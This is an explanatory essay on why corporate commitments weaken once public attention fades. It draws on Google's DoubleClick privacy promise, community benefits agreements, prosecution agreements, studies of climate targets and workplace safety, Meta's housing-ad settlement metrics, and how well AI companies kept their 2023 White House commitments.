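# What makes negotiated corporate commitments on technology enforceable after public attention fades

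## The kinds of negotiated commitment and how each is enforced

A negotiated commitment is a promise about future conduct that a company makes to a government, a community or the public in return for something, such as a permit, the end of a lawsuit or less pressure. Property developers promise local jobs to neighbourhood groups. Banks and drug makers promise prosecutors that they will reform. Technology companies promise to protect their users' data, and since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models have promised governments that they will test those models before release. Companies usually make such promises while many people are watching, but keeping them takes years, and hardly anyone is watching for most of that time.

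### A privacy promise, 2007 to 2016

In 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick, which delivered ads to other companies' websites and used cookies (small identifying files in a visitor's browser) to record which of those sites a person visited. Google already had records of people's searches and, through Gmail, many of their names. Privacy groups feared that it would combine the two sets of data.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that privacy would be the "number one priority" in any new advertising product. In September, at a Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 110-194*), Senator Charles Schumer filed a letter from Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, listing steps the company would take. Schumer called the commitments "significant and meaningful". Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the same senators that the merger should go forward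 only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, imposed privacy safeguards in a formal order.

The FTC closed its review in December without imposing any conditions, by four votes to one. The majority wrote in *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* (2007) that they had no legal authority to attach conditions unrelated to competition. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (2007), Harbour objected that the companies had made "no binding commitments" about merging their data. She would have asked for an auditable firewall between the two datasets, written into a consent agreement. She also wondered why Google would pay billions for DoubleClick if it had no plan to combine the data.

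Google kept the promise anyway for almost nine years. Even when it began to pool data across its own services in 2012, it left out DoubleClick's records. In the summer of 2016, it removed the promise from its privacy policy. The old wording, which The Independent printed, ruled out combining DoubleClick's cookie data with personally identifying information "unless we have your opt-in consent". Under the new wording, Google "may" combine them. Google made this the default for new accounts and asked existing users to opt in, under titles such as "Some new features for your Google account". Wired and the New York Times described the change as new controls for users. The public learned that the promise had been removed only that autumn, from ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*.

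EPIC (2016) recalled that it had predicted this in 2007. In December two other advocacy groups filed a complaint with the FTC, alleging that Google had deceived its users and broken legally binding commitments to the agency (Vijayan, 2016, *Advocacy Groups File FTC Complaint Over Google Privacy Policy Change*). The claim about binding commitments looks weak, since the FTC had closed its file without conditions. The data merger did eventually reach court, but in an antitrust case, sixteen years after the promise. According to AdExchanger's *Adam Heimlich Ad Tech Time Traveler*, the Justice Department argued in its 2023 complaint that the merger had proved "invaluable" to Google's monopoly in advertising technology.

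### Four instruments

Google had made a pledge, which is the weakest of the four forms that negotiated commitments usually take.

| Instrument | Who signs | What the company gets | Who can act on a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community benefits agreement | A developer and community groups, sometimes a city | Support for its project, or at least no opposition | The groups that signed, and the city if it is a party | A lawsuit or arbitration; damages or an order to perform |
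| Consent decree or consent order | The company and a government agency, or private plaintiffs in some court cases | An end to the case without a trial | The agency or the other party, through the courts | Punishment for contempt (decree) or civil penalties (order) |
| Deferred or non-prosecution agreement | The company and prosecutors | No criminal conviction | The prosecutors | Prosecution for the original crime |
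| Pledge | The company alone | Goodwill, less pressure | Nobody under the pledge itself | Bad publicity, occasionally a deception case |

A community benefits agreement (CBA) is a contract between a developer and a coalition of local groups, such as unions, churches and residents. The developer of a stadium, for example, needs permits, a zoning change or a subsidy, and local opposition could delay all of them. Coalitions typically ask for living wages, local hiring, affordable housing and money for neighbourhood services in return for their support, according to Salkin and Lavine's 2008 legal survey, *Understanding Community Benefits Agreements*. The bargain depends on the developer needing that support. When a coalition demanded a CBA from the grocery chain Tesco in 2007, Tesco declined to negotiate, apparently because it thought it could open its Californian shops without one.

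Contract law generally lets only the signatories enforce a contract, so lawyers advise every group in a coalition to sign separately in case the coalition dissolves. Residents who did not sign might argue that the contract was made for their benefit, but some community benefits agreements (CBAs) expressly deny them the right to enforce it. A city can also enforce the promises if it includes them in a development agreement, a contract in which it freezes its zoning rules for a project in exchange for public benefits. When Salkin and Lavine wrote, only about a dozen states had authorised development agreements, and no court had yet tested a CBA. It was also unclear whether the community gives the developer anything of legal value in return. Salkin and Lavine thought a promise not to sue would stand up better than a promise to speak in favour of the project at a planning meeting.

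A consent decree is a settlement of a lawsuit that the judge issues as a court order, so a company that breaks it can be punished for contempt. A consent order works similarly, except that an agency such as the FTC issues it and can seek civil penalties for a breach. The company avoids a trial and usually admits no wrongdoing. In return, the enforcer has a simpler case if the company breaks the order, because it has to prove only the breach and not that the original conduct was illegal. Harbour's firewall would have given the FTC that advantage for as long as the order lasted. A court-approved class settlement gives private plaintiffs a similar advantage. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reported that a settlement approved by a federal judge in March 2026 requires Google to launch a tool within 30 days that lets account holders keep their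 data out of advertising auctions, and to maintain it for three years.

Prosecutors use deferred and non-prosecution agreements when they have a criminal case against a company but fear that a conviction would harm people who had no part in the crime. Larence (2009), in *Corporate Crime*, testimony for Congress's audit office, gave the usual example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that failed after a conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. Thousands of people lost their jobs. Prosecutors file charges but postpone pursuing them under a deferred prosecution agreement, and file none under a non-prosecution agreement. Under both, the company admits the facts, cooperates, usually pays a fine, and often accepts new duties. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, counted 185 of these agreements from 2008 to 2014, excluding antitrust, tax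 and environmental cases. Of these, 152 required the company to run a compliance programme, and 58 required it to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks compliance and reports to the authorities. Larence found monitors in 26 of the 57 agreements her office had reviewed by 2009. The companies paid these monitors, and the Justice Department typically chose them.

Prosecutors decide whether the company has broken the agreement, and courts have largely refused to second-guess them. If they prosecute, they can use the company's own admission as evidence, which makes conviction almost certain. In 2008 the Justice Department concluded that the Aibel Group had not met its obligations, and the company pleaded guilty to the original offence, paid $4.2 million and went on probation for two years. Arlen and Kahan stress how unusual this power is. Under one of these agreements, a company can face criminal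 punishment for a poor compliance programme alone, whereas ordinarily an employee must also commit a crime.

When a company makes a pledge, no contract, order or statute backs it. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, said it would spend $1 billion over ten years on up to 20,000 homes for teachers, nurses and other essential workers in a region where its hiring had helped raise housing costs. By 2025 the effort had stalled, according to GlobeSt's *Meta's Billion Dollar Housing Pledge Stalls After Early Momentum* (2025), and the workers had no contract under which they could sue.

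Pledges have some legal force. As Harbour noted, a company that breaks a privacy promise may face charges of deceiving consumers. The data broker ChoicePoint paid $10 million in penalties and $5 million in redress in 2006, in a case that rested on its failure to follow its own stated policies. Deception law is most effective against a company that breaks a promise it still displays, and less effective against one that rewrites the promise and asks for consent, as Google said it had done.

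### The chain behind every commitment

Legal form alone doesn't make a commitment last, because a contract that nobody reads can be as ineffective as a pledge. The promise must be possible to check, and someone must observe what the company does. Someone must also have both the right to act on a breach and a motive to use it, and a breach must leave the company worse off. These conditions must hold for as long as the company would gain by walking away. Strength in one does little to make up for weakness in another.

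The terms of a written agreement with a state government can change without the public having any way to notice. Researchers who requested the contracts behind a Texas job-subsidy programme found that 46 companies, over a quarter of those taking part, had renegotiated their deals with the state, mostly to promise fewer jobs. They reported in The Conversation's *Amazon HQ2 Texas experience shows why New Yorkers should be skeptical* that the governor's office had announced none of the changes.

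The party with the right to enforce a commitment may also lack the motive to do so. Salkin and Lavine describe a case in which the parties put all the community benefits into a city's development agreement, and the community groups signed no agreement of their own. If officials later preferred not to quarrel with the developer, the groups might have had no way to enforce the commitments. Coalitions that negotiate a community benefits agreement (CBA) have both the right and the motive, but they often struggle to find the energy and money to monitor it for years. A developer can fund the monitoring, but that may make the monitoring less independent.

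Google's 2007 promise was weak in nearly every respect. Outsiders could read the privacy policy but could not inspect the databases, and no one was assigned to monitor compliance. The FTC had said it lacked the authority to impose the promise as a condition. The promise had no end date, but Google could delete it at any time.

### When breaking a promise pays

A simple model puts these parts together. Suppose a company compares the cost of keeping a promise with the cost it can expect from breaking it. It complies while

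c < p(L + R)

where c is the yearly cost of complying, p the chance that someone finds a breach and acts on it, L the legal loss that follows (penalties, damages, a lost approval) and R the loss of reputation. The first links of the chain, from a checkable promise to a willing enforcer, determine p. The cost of breach is L + R. The term determines for how many years the inequality has to hold.

The figures below are illustrative. Complying costs the company $10 million a year throughout.

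| Situation | p | L | R | Expected cost of breach | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under public attention | 20% | $200m | $50m | $50m | Comply |
| After attention fades | 3% | $200m | $0 | $6m | Breach |
| Faded, with better detection | 10% | $200m | $0 | $20m | Comply |
| Faded, with a larger penalty | 3% | $400m | $0 | $12m | Comply |

Once public attention fades, the company saves $4 million a year by breaking its commitment. It would lose money instead if the chance of detection rose above 5% or the legal loss exceeded about $333 million.

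Of the two changes, the fall in p made the company defect. If the reputational penalty had dropped to zero while p stayed at 20%, a breach would still have cost $40 million, and the company would have complied comfortably. If p had dropped to 3% with the reputational penalty intact, a breach would have cost only $7.5 million, and the company would have defected. In this example, then, the punishment of bad publicity matters less than having people who look for breaches and act on them.

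For a pure pledge, L is zero. With the same numbers, a breach under full attention costs $10 million, which just matches the cost of complying. After attention fades, a breach costs nothing at any value of p. Even an inspector who caught every breach would not change the company's calculation, unless the finding revived the publicity or gave somebody grounds to sue.

R is probably above zero for companies that repeatedly deal with the same governments. *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise in Return for State Aid?* (2022) found that firms that met their job targets in one state were more likely to win later subsidies there and in other states. The link was stronger in the same state and in later years, when officials were more likely to know how the first deal had turned out. Some of this may only reflect that growing firms both meet their targets and attract subsidies. Still, officials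 who keep records can take a broken promise into account long after press coverage ends.

The model also treats c as fixed, but the DoubleClick case suggests that it can change. Google said it changed its policy because the "smartphone revolution" had led people to use many devices, and it wanted its advertising to follow them from one to another. If that is right, keeping the promise had become more costly since 2007, and a penalty large enough to deter a breach in the first year might have been too small by the ninth.

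The people within a company also have different incentives. Arlen and Kahan note that managers sometimes gain personally from tolerating misconduct while shareholders pay the fine, so a larger L may have little effect on the people making the decision. They propose assigning duties to named individuals or giving oversight to outsiders. Internal norms can also discourage a breach, because staff who believe in their employer's promise may argue against breaking it, refuse to work on the breach or tell a reporter. Such norms may partly explain why Google kept its data separate for nine years even though the inequality, on any plausible figures, gave it little reason to.

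Finally, the model assumes that everyone can recognise a breach. Google maintained that its change was "100% optional", and the sentence it deleted had always allowed the combination if a user opted in. The groups that complained to the FTC replied that users had agreed to an offer of "new features" without understanding what they were giving up. At least for existing users, both sides could claim that the same promise supported their position.

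## What public attention adds to compliance, and what is lost when it ends

Studies of climate targets, workplace safety and local newspapers mostly support the assumption in the model above that people become much less likely to act on a breach once the public stops watching. They also suggest that publicity works best when somebody can use it.

### Why coverage fades

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the classic account of why the public loses interest, which he called the "issue-attention cycle." It has five stages. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually learn what the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention shifts to a newer issue. After that,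 the original problem attracts only occasional bursts of interest.

Companies tend to make promises while the public is alarmed, before anyone has worked out the cost, and have to keep them after the public has lost interest. Downs expected this cycle of alarm and boredom mainly for problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, while benefiting a majority or a powerful few. The neighbours of a new stadium are a good example of such a minority.

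### When nobody reports the outcome

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported these targets to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The researchers counted a target as "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final year's results.

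| Outcome | Companies | Share | Outcomes the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the companies whose target disappeared. Its financial statements did not mention the target when 2020 arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead. Among the companies that had promised a fixed cut in total emissions and then went silent, 63% would have missed their target, judging by the emissions they disclosed. Some companies may have dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

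Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in their share prices, their environmental ratings, the tone of their media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Ratings and media tone had improved when companies announced the targets, so a company could benefit from making a promise without facing a measurable penalty for missing it.

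The study provides less evidence on the effect of publicity, because the press covered only three of the 88 failures. Two of these, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, were reported in headlines. The two companies' shares then fell by 4% to 6% more than expected over about two weeks, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with publicity about a failure harming the company.

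Most of these promises were never widely known, since the media covered the original announcements of only 89 companies. The study is therefore better evidence about obscure promises than about well-known ones that the public later forgot. It also relies on companies' own reports and leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP.

Reporters seem to have depended on companies to tell them how the targets turned out. Twelve companies issued press releases announcing success, and all twelve got coverage. None issued a press release about a failure. The three failures that reached the news were ones the companies had admitted in their own sustainability reports.

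### What publicity changes

A regulator can publicize violations that a company would rather not disclose. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others, and OSHA kept it secret. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and compared later inspection results near workplaces just above the cutoff with those near workplaces just below it.

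He estimated that one press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbouring workplaces, a drop of 73%. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement.

The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. The raw difference between the two groups of neighbours was 0.4 violations, or about 17%. Johnson scaled this up to estimate the effect of an actual press release, a standard method that also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and its upper end is more than the 2.3 violations inspectors found on average to begin with.

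The effect showed no clear sign of fading over three years. The raw reduction was 0.42 violations in the first six months, 0.70 in the next six, 0.37 in the second year and 0.50 in the third, although each estimate is imprecise. Few people would remember a story about a fine at a nearby factory for that long. Employers were probably responding to the risk of appearing in a future press release, which lasted as long as OSHA kept issuing them.

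Newspaper closures provide a test of what happens when public attention falls. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 workplaces belonging to listed companies. Over the next three years, violations at these workplaces rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to workplaces in areas that had kept their newspapers. The increase came mainly in counties with a single newspaper and at companies that the local press had covered heavily.

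A newspaper may close because the local economy is failing, and a failing economy might itself lead companies to cut corners. To address this, Heese and colleagues looked at closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Violations and penalties rose after these closures too. In a smaller sample of 862 workplaces, releases of toxic chemicals rose by about 18%.

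The 15.2% figure is uncertain. The average workplace had a violation only about once every six years, so its penalties in most years were zero, and the percentage depends heavily on how researchers treat those zeros. The study also counts only the violations that regulators detected, so if newspapers had been helping regulators find them, the true increase was larger.

Both studies concern laws that inspectors enforce with fines, so publicity added to an existing legal penalty. Neither study shows that publicity would have the same effect on compliance with a pledge.

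### The racial-equity pledges of 2020

The pledges that followed the murder of George Floyd by police in Minneapolis in May 2020 come closer to that case. American companies promised about $50 billion for racial equity. *American companies pledged $50 billion to Black communities* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2021) reported that most of it had not materialised a year later. Estimates of how much had been delivered varied widely. The research firm Creative Investment Research, which tracked press releases, put the spending at $250 million, according to Marketplace's *Who's following up on corporate pledges of diversity* (2021). Washington Post reporters could confirm $1.7 billion, according to Racket, a Minnesota news site.

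Some pledges ran for several years, so low spending in the first year does not prove that companies broke their word. The sevenfold gap between the two estimates shows how hard it was for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. The research firm's chief executive, William Michael Cunningham, proposed that companies give an independent trustee the power to track their pledges.

Companies moved faster where the public could easily see the result. Within a year of the protests, 31% of new directors at the large American companies in the S&P 500 were Black, according to *Boardroom racial diversity*. In *Racial Rhetoric or Reality*, Fairfax (2022) saw grounds for "cautious optimism" because many companies that had issued statements were following through by the first anniversary, at least on their boards.

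Law and Tan (2025), in *Diversity Tokenism*, compared companies based in counties with and without Black Lives Matter protests from 2014 to 2021. According to Nanyang Technological University's summary, *The Hidden Cost of Corporate Diversity Pledges* (2025), the share of Black directors rose by 0.2 percentage points after protests, while the share of directors from other minorities fell by 0.5 points. The share of Black employees fell by 0.1 points, and the declines were sharpest where protests were largest. These changes are small, and the study did not compare companies that made pledges with companies that didn't. Still, the results suggest that companies under pressure put their effort into what the public was watching.

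HR Brew's *Five years after George Floyd's murder, many companies have backed away* (2025) reported that many employers had abandoned their pledges or stopped talking about them by 2025. The shareholder advocacy group As You Sow counted 277 companies with a top executive in charge of diversity in March 2024 and 146 in April 2026. Fading attention does not fully explain this retreat. Activists had begun to attack companies for their diversity programmes, so keeping a pledge could now harm a company more than dropping it.

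### Press, officials and negotiating groups

Press coverage usually fades first, while government agencies can keep working on a problem for decades. Downs observed that institutions created at the height of concern "almost always persist". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his theory on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as creating, replacing or abolishing an agency. In five policy areas, including welfare and transport, this activity was on average 66% higher after its peak decade than before it. This is a rough measure, since an agency can reorganise without doing its job any better.

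The newspaper study offers more direct evidence. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in the number of OSHA inspections after a local newspaper closed, so officials kept inspecting but did not inspect more to make up for the lost coverage. Officials can also prompt new coverage. Johnson showed that after OSHA adopted its 2009 rule, the number of newspaper articles about safety violations rose almost one for one with the number of press releases.

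An agency that survives may still let a particular promise slip, as Texas officials did with their job-subsidy deals.

The groups that negotiated a commitment, or that it protects, have the most lasting reason to care about it. They also seem to strongly affect whether publicity works. Johnson found that press releases improved safety only where unions were strong. The raw reduction within ten kilometres was 0.46 violations per inspection in counties with above-average unionisation and zero in the others. He attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions, and to employers acting early to avoid those demands. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) noted that the decline of unions and local newspapers might therefore weaken the policy.

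A group can run out of resources to monitor a commitment while it still cares about it, as many coalitions behind community benefits agreements find. A union that collects dues and bargains every few years will probably outlast a coalition that formed to fight one stadium.

In *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, journalists said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could partly replace local newspapers in monitoring companies. But rating agencies seem poorly suited to checking whether a company kept a specific promise. They raised companies' environmental scores for announcing climate targets and did not lower them for missing those targets. Diversity raters similarly rewarded companies for adding Black directors even when the workforce had become no more diverse.

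### Can quiet help?

Companies might carry out some commitments better without public attention. Engineers and lawyers could work through difficult problems at their own pace and admit setbacks without causing a scandal. Managers would have less reason to favour whatever looks good in a press release.

Direct tests of this view are hard to find, but some of the evidence above fits it. Jiang and colleagues warn that publicity may harm honest companies more than those that hide their failures, since the press covered only failures that companies had admitted. They also found that companies met fewer of their targets in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, because more of the targets there disappeared. Companies under greater pressure may prefer to drop a target than be seen to miss it. The changes in boardrooms after the protests also suggest that public attention can distort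 what a company works on.

Other evidence suggests that public attention improves compliance. Violations rose when newspapers closed. Companies whose emissions received more media coverage met their climate targets more often and dropped fewer of them, although companies that were doing well may have sought the coverage. Publicity can also help with the technical work. When FedEx disclosed that a limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel was holding it back, trade publications began to examine the shortage, which other companies faced too. Google's DoubleClick promise lasted through years of little public attention, but it also ended with little publicity.

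The argument for less public attention is strongest when a company still has to answer to someone. An engineer can admit a setback to a well-informed inspector without creating a headline, and the inspector can still act if the company stops trying. If nobody is checking, the company is as free to give up as to work carefully. For public targets, Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce results on fixed dates, as they do with earnings. A company that admitted a failure would then share the news with other companies, and one that said nothing would be easier to spot.

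## How precisely the promise is written

When Google changed its privacy policy in 2016, the company and its critics read the same sentence and disagreed about whether Google had broken its promise. Such a dispute benefits the company, because an enforcer who can't say what counts as a breach will hesitate to act. In the model above, vague wording lowers p even when many people are watching.

Three commitments from the 2020s show how much wording can vary. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US Justice Department to meet numerical targets for its housing ads. In 2023 AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and protect children, among other things, but did not specify how much they would do. In 2024 a group of technology companies signed a similarly loose accord on elections.

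### Meta's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses the kind of people it wants to reach, and Meta's software then decides which of them see the ad. The US government alleged that this software violated the Fair Housing Act by relying partly on characteristics such as race and sex to deliver housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled in June 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and to build a "Variance Reduction System" (VRS), which would make the people who saw each housing ad more like the group the advertiser had chosen. A federal judge entered the settlement as a court order, so it works like a consent decree.

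Nobody knew yet how well such a system could perform, so the settlement left the targets blank. The two sides had until December to agree on them, and in the meantime Meta had to report on its tests every month. If they failed to agree, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and both sides would return to the lawsuit. They agreed in January 2023, after the judge gave them a few extra days.

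The targets compare two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw the housing ad. Meta weights each eligible user by the number of ads they saw in those 30 days, so someone who saw 900 ads counts three times as much as someone who saw 300.

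The gap between the two audiences, which the settlement calls the variance, is

variance = ½ × Σ |e − d|

where e is a group's share of the impressions (single showings of an ad) that the eligible audience received from all advertisers, d is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad, and the sum runs over all the groups. The result is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. It has little to do with what statisticians call variance.

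Suppose that a landlord's ad for a flat appears 2,000 times. The figures are invented.

| Group | Share of eligible audience (e) | Impressions of the ad | Share of impressions (d) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 1,260 | 63% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 360 | 18% | 2 points |
| African American | 15% | 180 | 9% | 6 points |
| Other | 10% | 200 | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 16 points, and the variance is half that, or 8%. To close the gap, Meta would have to move 160 of the 2,000 impressions away from white users, 120 to African American users and 40 to Hispanic users. Meta calculates the variance for sex separately. If women made up 52% of the eligible audience and received 55% of the impressions, that variance would be 3%.

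The VRS is meant to narrow these gaps while an ad is running. Ads compete in an auction for each chance to appear, and Meta normally bids on the advertiser's behalf. When the system detects that an ad is reaching too few people in some group, it raises the bid for users whose seeing the ad would likely correct the imbalance and lowers it for others.

In their joint letter to the court, Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set targets for the share of ads with a variance of no more than 10% and the share with no more than 5%, so not every ad has to match its eligible audience. The landlord's ad would meet both limits for sex, but only the 10% limit for race. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The vast majority of ads had more than 1,000 impressions, and the targets for those ads were as follows:

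| Measure | Target by April 2023 | Target by August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions.

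The results in the last column come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department accepted it as the outside reviewer. Every four months Meta sends Guidehouse a compliance report, which Guidehouse either verifies or explains why it can't. If Meta misses a target, it has to explain the cause and describe its remedy. If it misses in two consecutive periods, the parties can start a dispute procedure that may end in court.

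Meta did not give Guidehouse data on individual users, so the firm tested the calculation in Meta's software on 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads. It then recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each real ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tried counting every ad with doubtful data as a failure. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, this lowered the share that met the 10% level for race from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. These tests make a calculation error unlikely, but they could not show whether Meta's totals were right.

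Guidehouse verified compliance in all five periods from January 2023 to August 2024. Meta's margin was smallest in late 2023, the first period under the final targets, when Guidehouse put the same race measure at 81.3%. The results then improved although the targets did not rise, so Meta doesn't seem to have aimed only at the minimum. Part of the improvement may come from a rule change in 2024, when the reports began to include ads that were already running at the start of the period.

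The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there seems to be no public account of what happened then. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case still listed only five reports, the last from October 2024, though three more should have followed by then. They may exist, because the settlement required Guidehouse to send its findings to the department and to Meta but did not require anyone to publish them. However, Meta had pledged in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to post the reports "on an ongoing basis".

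Meta had to run the system only while the settlement was in force. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta has been free since June 2026 to change the system or switch it off, as long as it obeys the Fair Housing Act.

### Meeting a target and missing its purpose

The settlement was meant to give people fairer access to housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways Meta could meet every target without making access fairer.

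The targets count impressions, not people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each account for half the impressions. If the eligible audience were also evenly split, the variance would be zero.

The targets also give every ad the same weight, whatever its size. Meta could concentrate on small ads and leave the largest ones among the 19% that may exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public archive, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has done this, but the targets would allow it.

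Finally, Meta could equalise the audiences by showing an ad less often to the group that had been seeing it most, without showing it more often to anyone else.

The landlord's ad shows another weakness in the formula. African American users made up 15% of the eligible audience but received 9% of the ad's impressions, 40% less than their share would predict. The ad still passes at the 10% level. An ad could pass even the stricter test without being shown to anyone in a group that made up 5% of the eligible audience.

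Imana and colleagues also tested the real system. They bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the VRS on. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people reached rose by 12%. An ad for a hair product, which Meta's software tended to show to Black women, provided some evidence of levelling down. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on.

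These were one-day, $20 ads aimed at voters in North Carolina, and larger campaigns might turn out differently. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average delivery of their own VRS ads as a benchmark, which probably makes the VRS look better than it is. Still, the results suggest that Meta met the settlement's metrics while shifting some of the burden to advertisers and users, which those metrics didn't cover. Splitting an ad's budget between groups, an alternative the researchers tried, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS.

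Fixing most of these gaps requires more numbers. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached, setting separate targets for large and small ads, and explicitly addressing levelling down.

Meta volunteered to extend its changes to job and credit ads (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*), but it had no targets to meet for them. Imana and colleagues also tested these categories, running the hair-product ad under each label and recording the share of its impressions that went to Black users.

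| Label on the ad | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special label (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| Housing (settlement targets) | 43–44% |

Their benchmark for a balanced audience was 42%. The voluntary version therefore did little, although Meta said it used the same system. This evidence comes from a single ad tested on three audiences. The housing targets also came with a reviewer and a judge, so precise wording was not the only difference. But job and credit ads had no published targets, so nobody could say that Meta had broken its promise.

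### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour by having people attack them (red-teaming), to protect the models' weights and to report publicly on what the models can do. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

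The voluntary commitments to the White House ran to three pages and included no test for whether a company had done enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write their own tests in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no indicator, then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

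The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

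The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the study. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed results give 23% because Palantir, one of those 11, receives full marks there.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could do everything it had promised on security and still score zero. Companies also have the best reason to say little about security, since a detailed account of their defences might help a thief. The low score may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect, although Wang and colleagues point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

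High scores can also mislead. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents, so a company could earn a point by describing something it did, whether or not it did it well. Many companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The wording was hard to apply, even for people trying to be fair. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, when random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguity in the text. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A stricter scorer could have refused the point, and nothing in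 the commitments would show which decision was right.

The promises were unclear even about which models they covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this meant that a company that signed but never surpassed GPT-4 would have no obligations under most of the commitments. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one each company had already produced.

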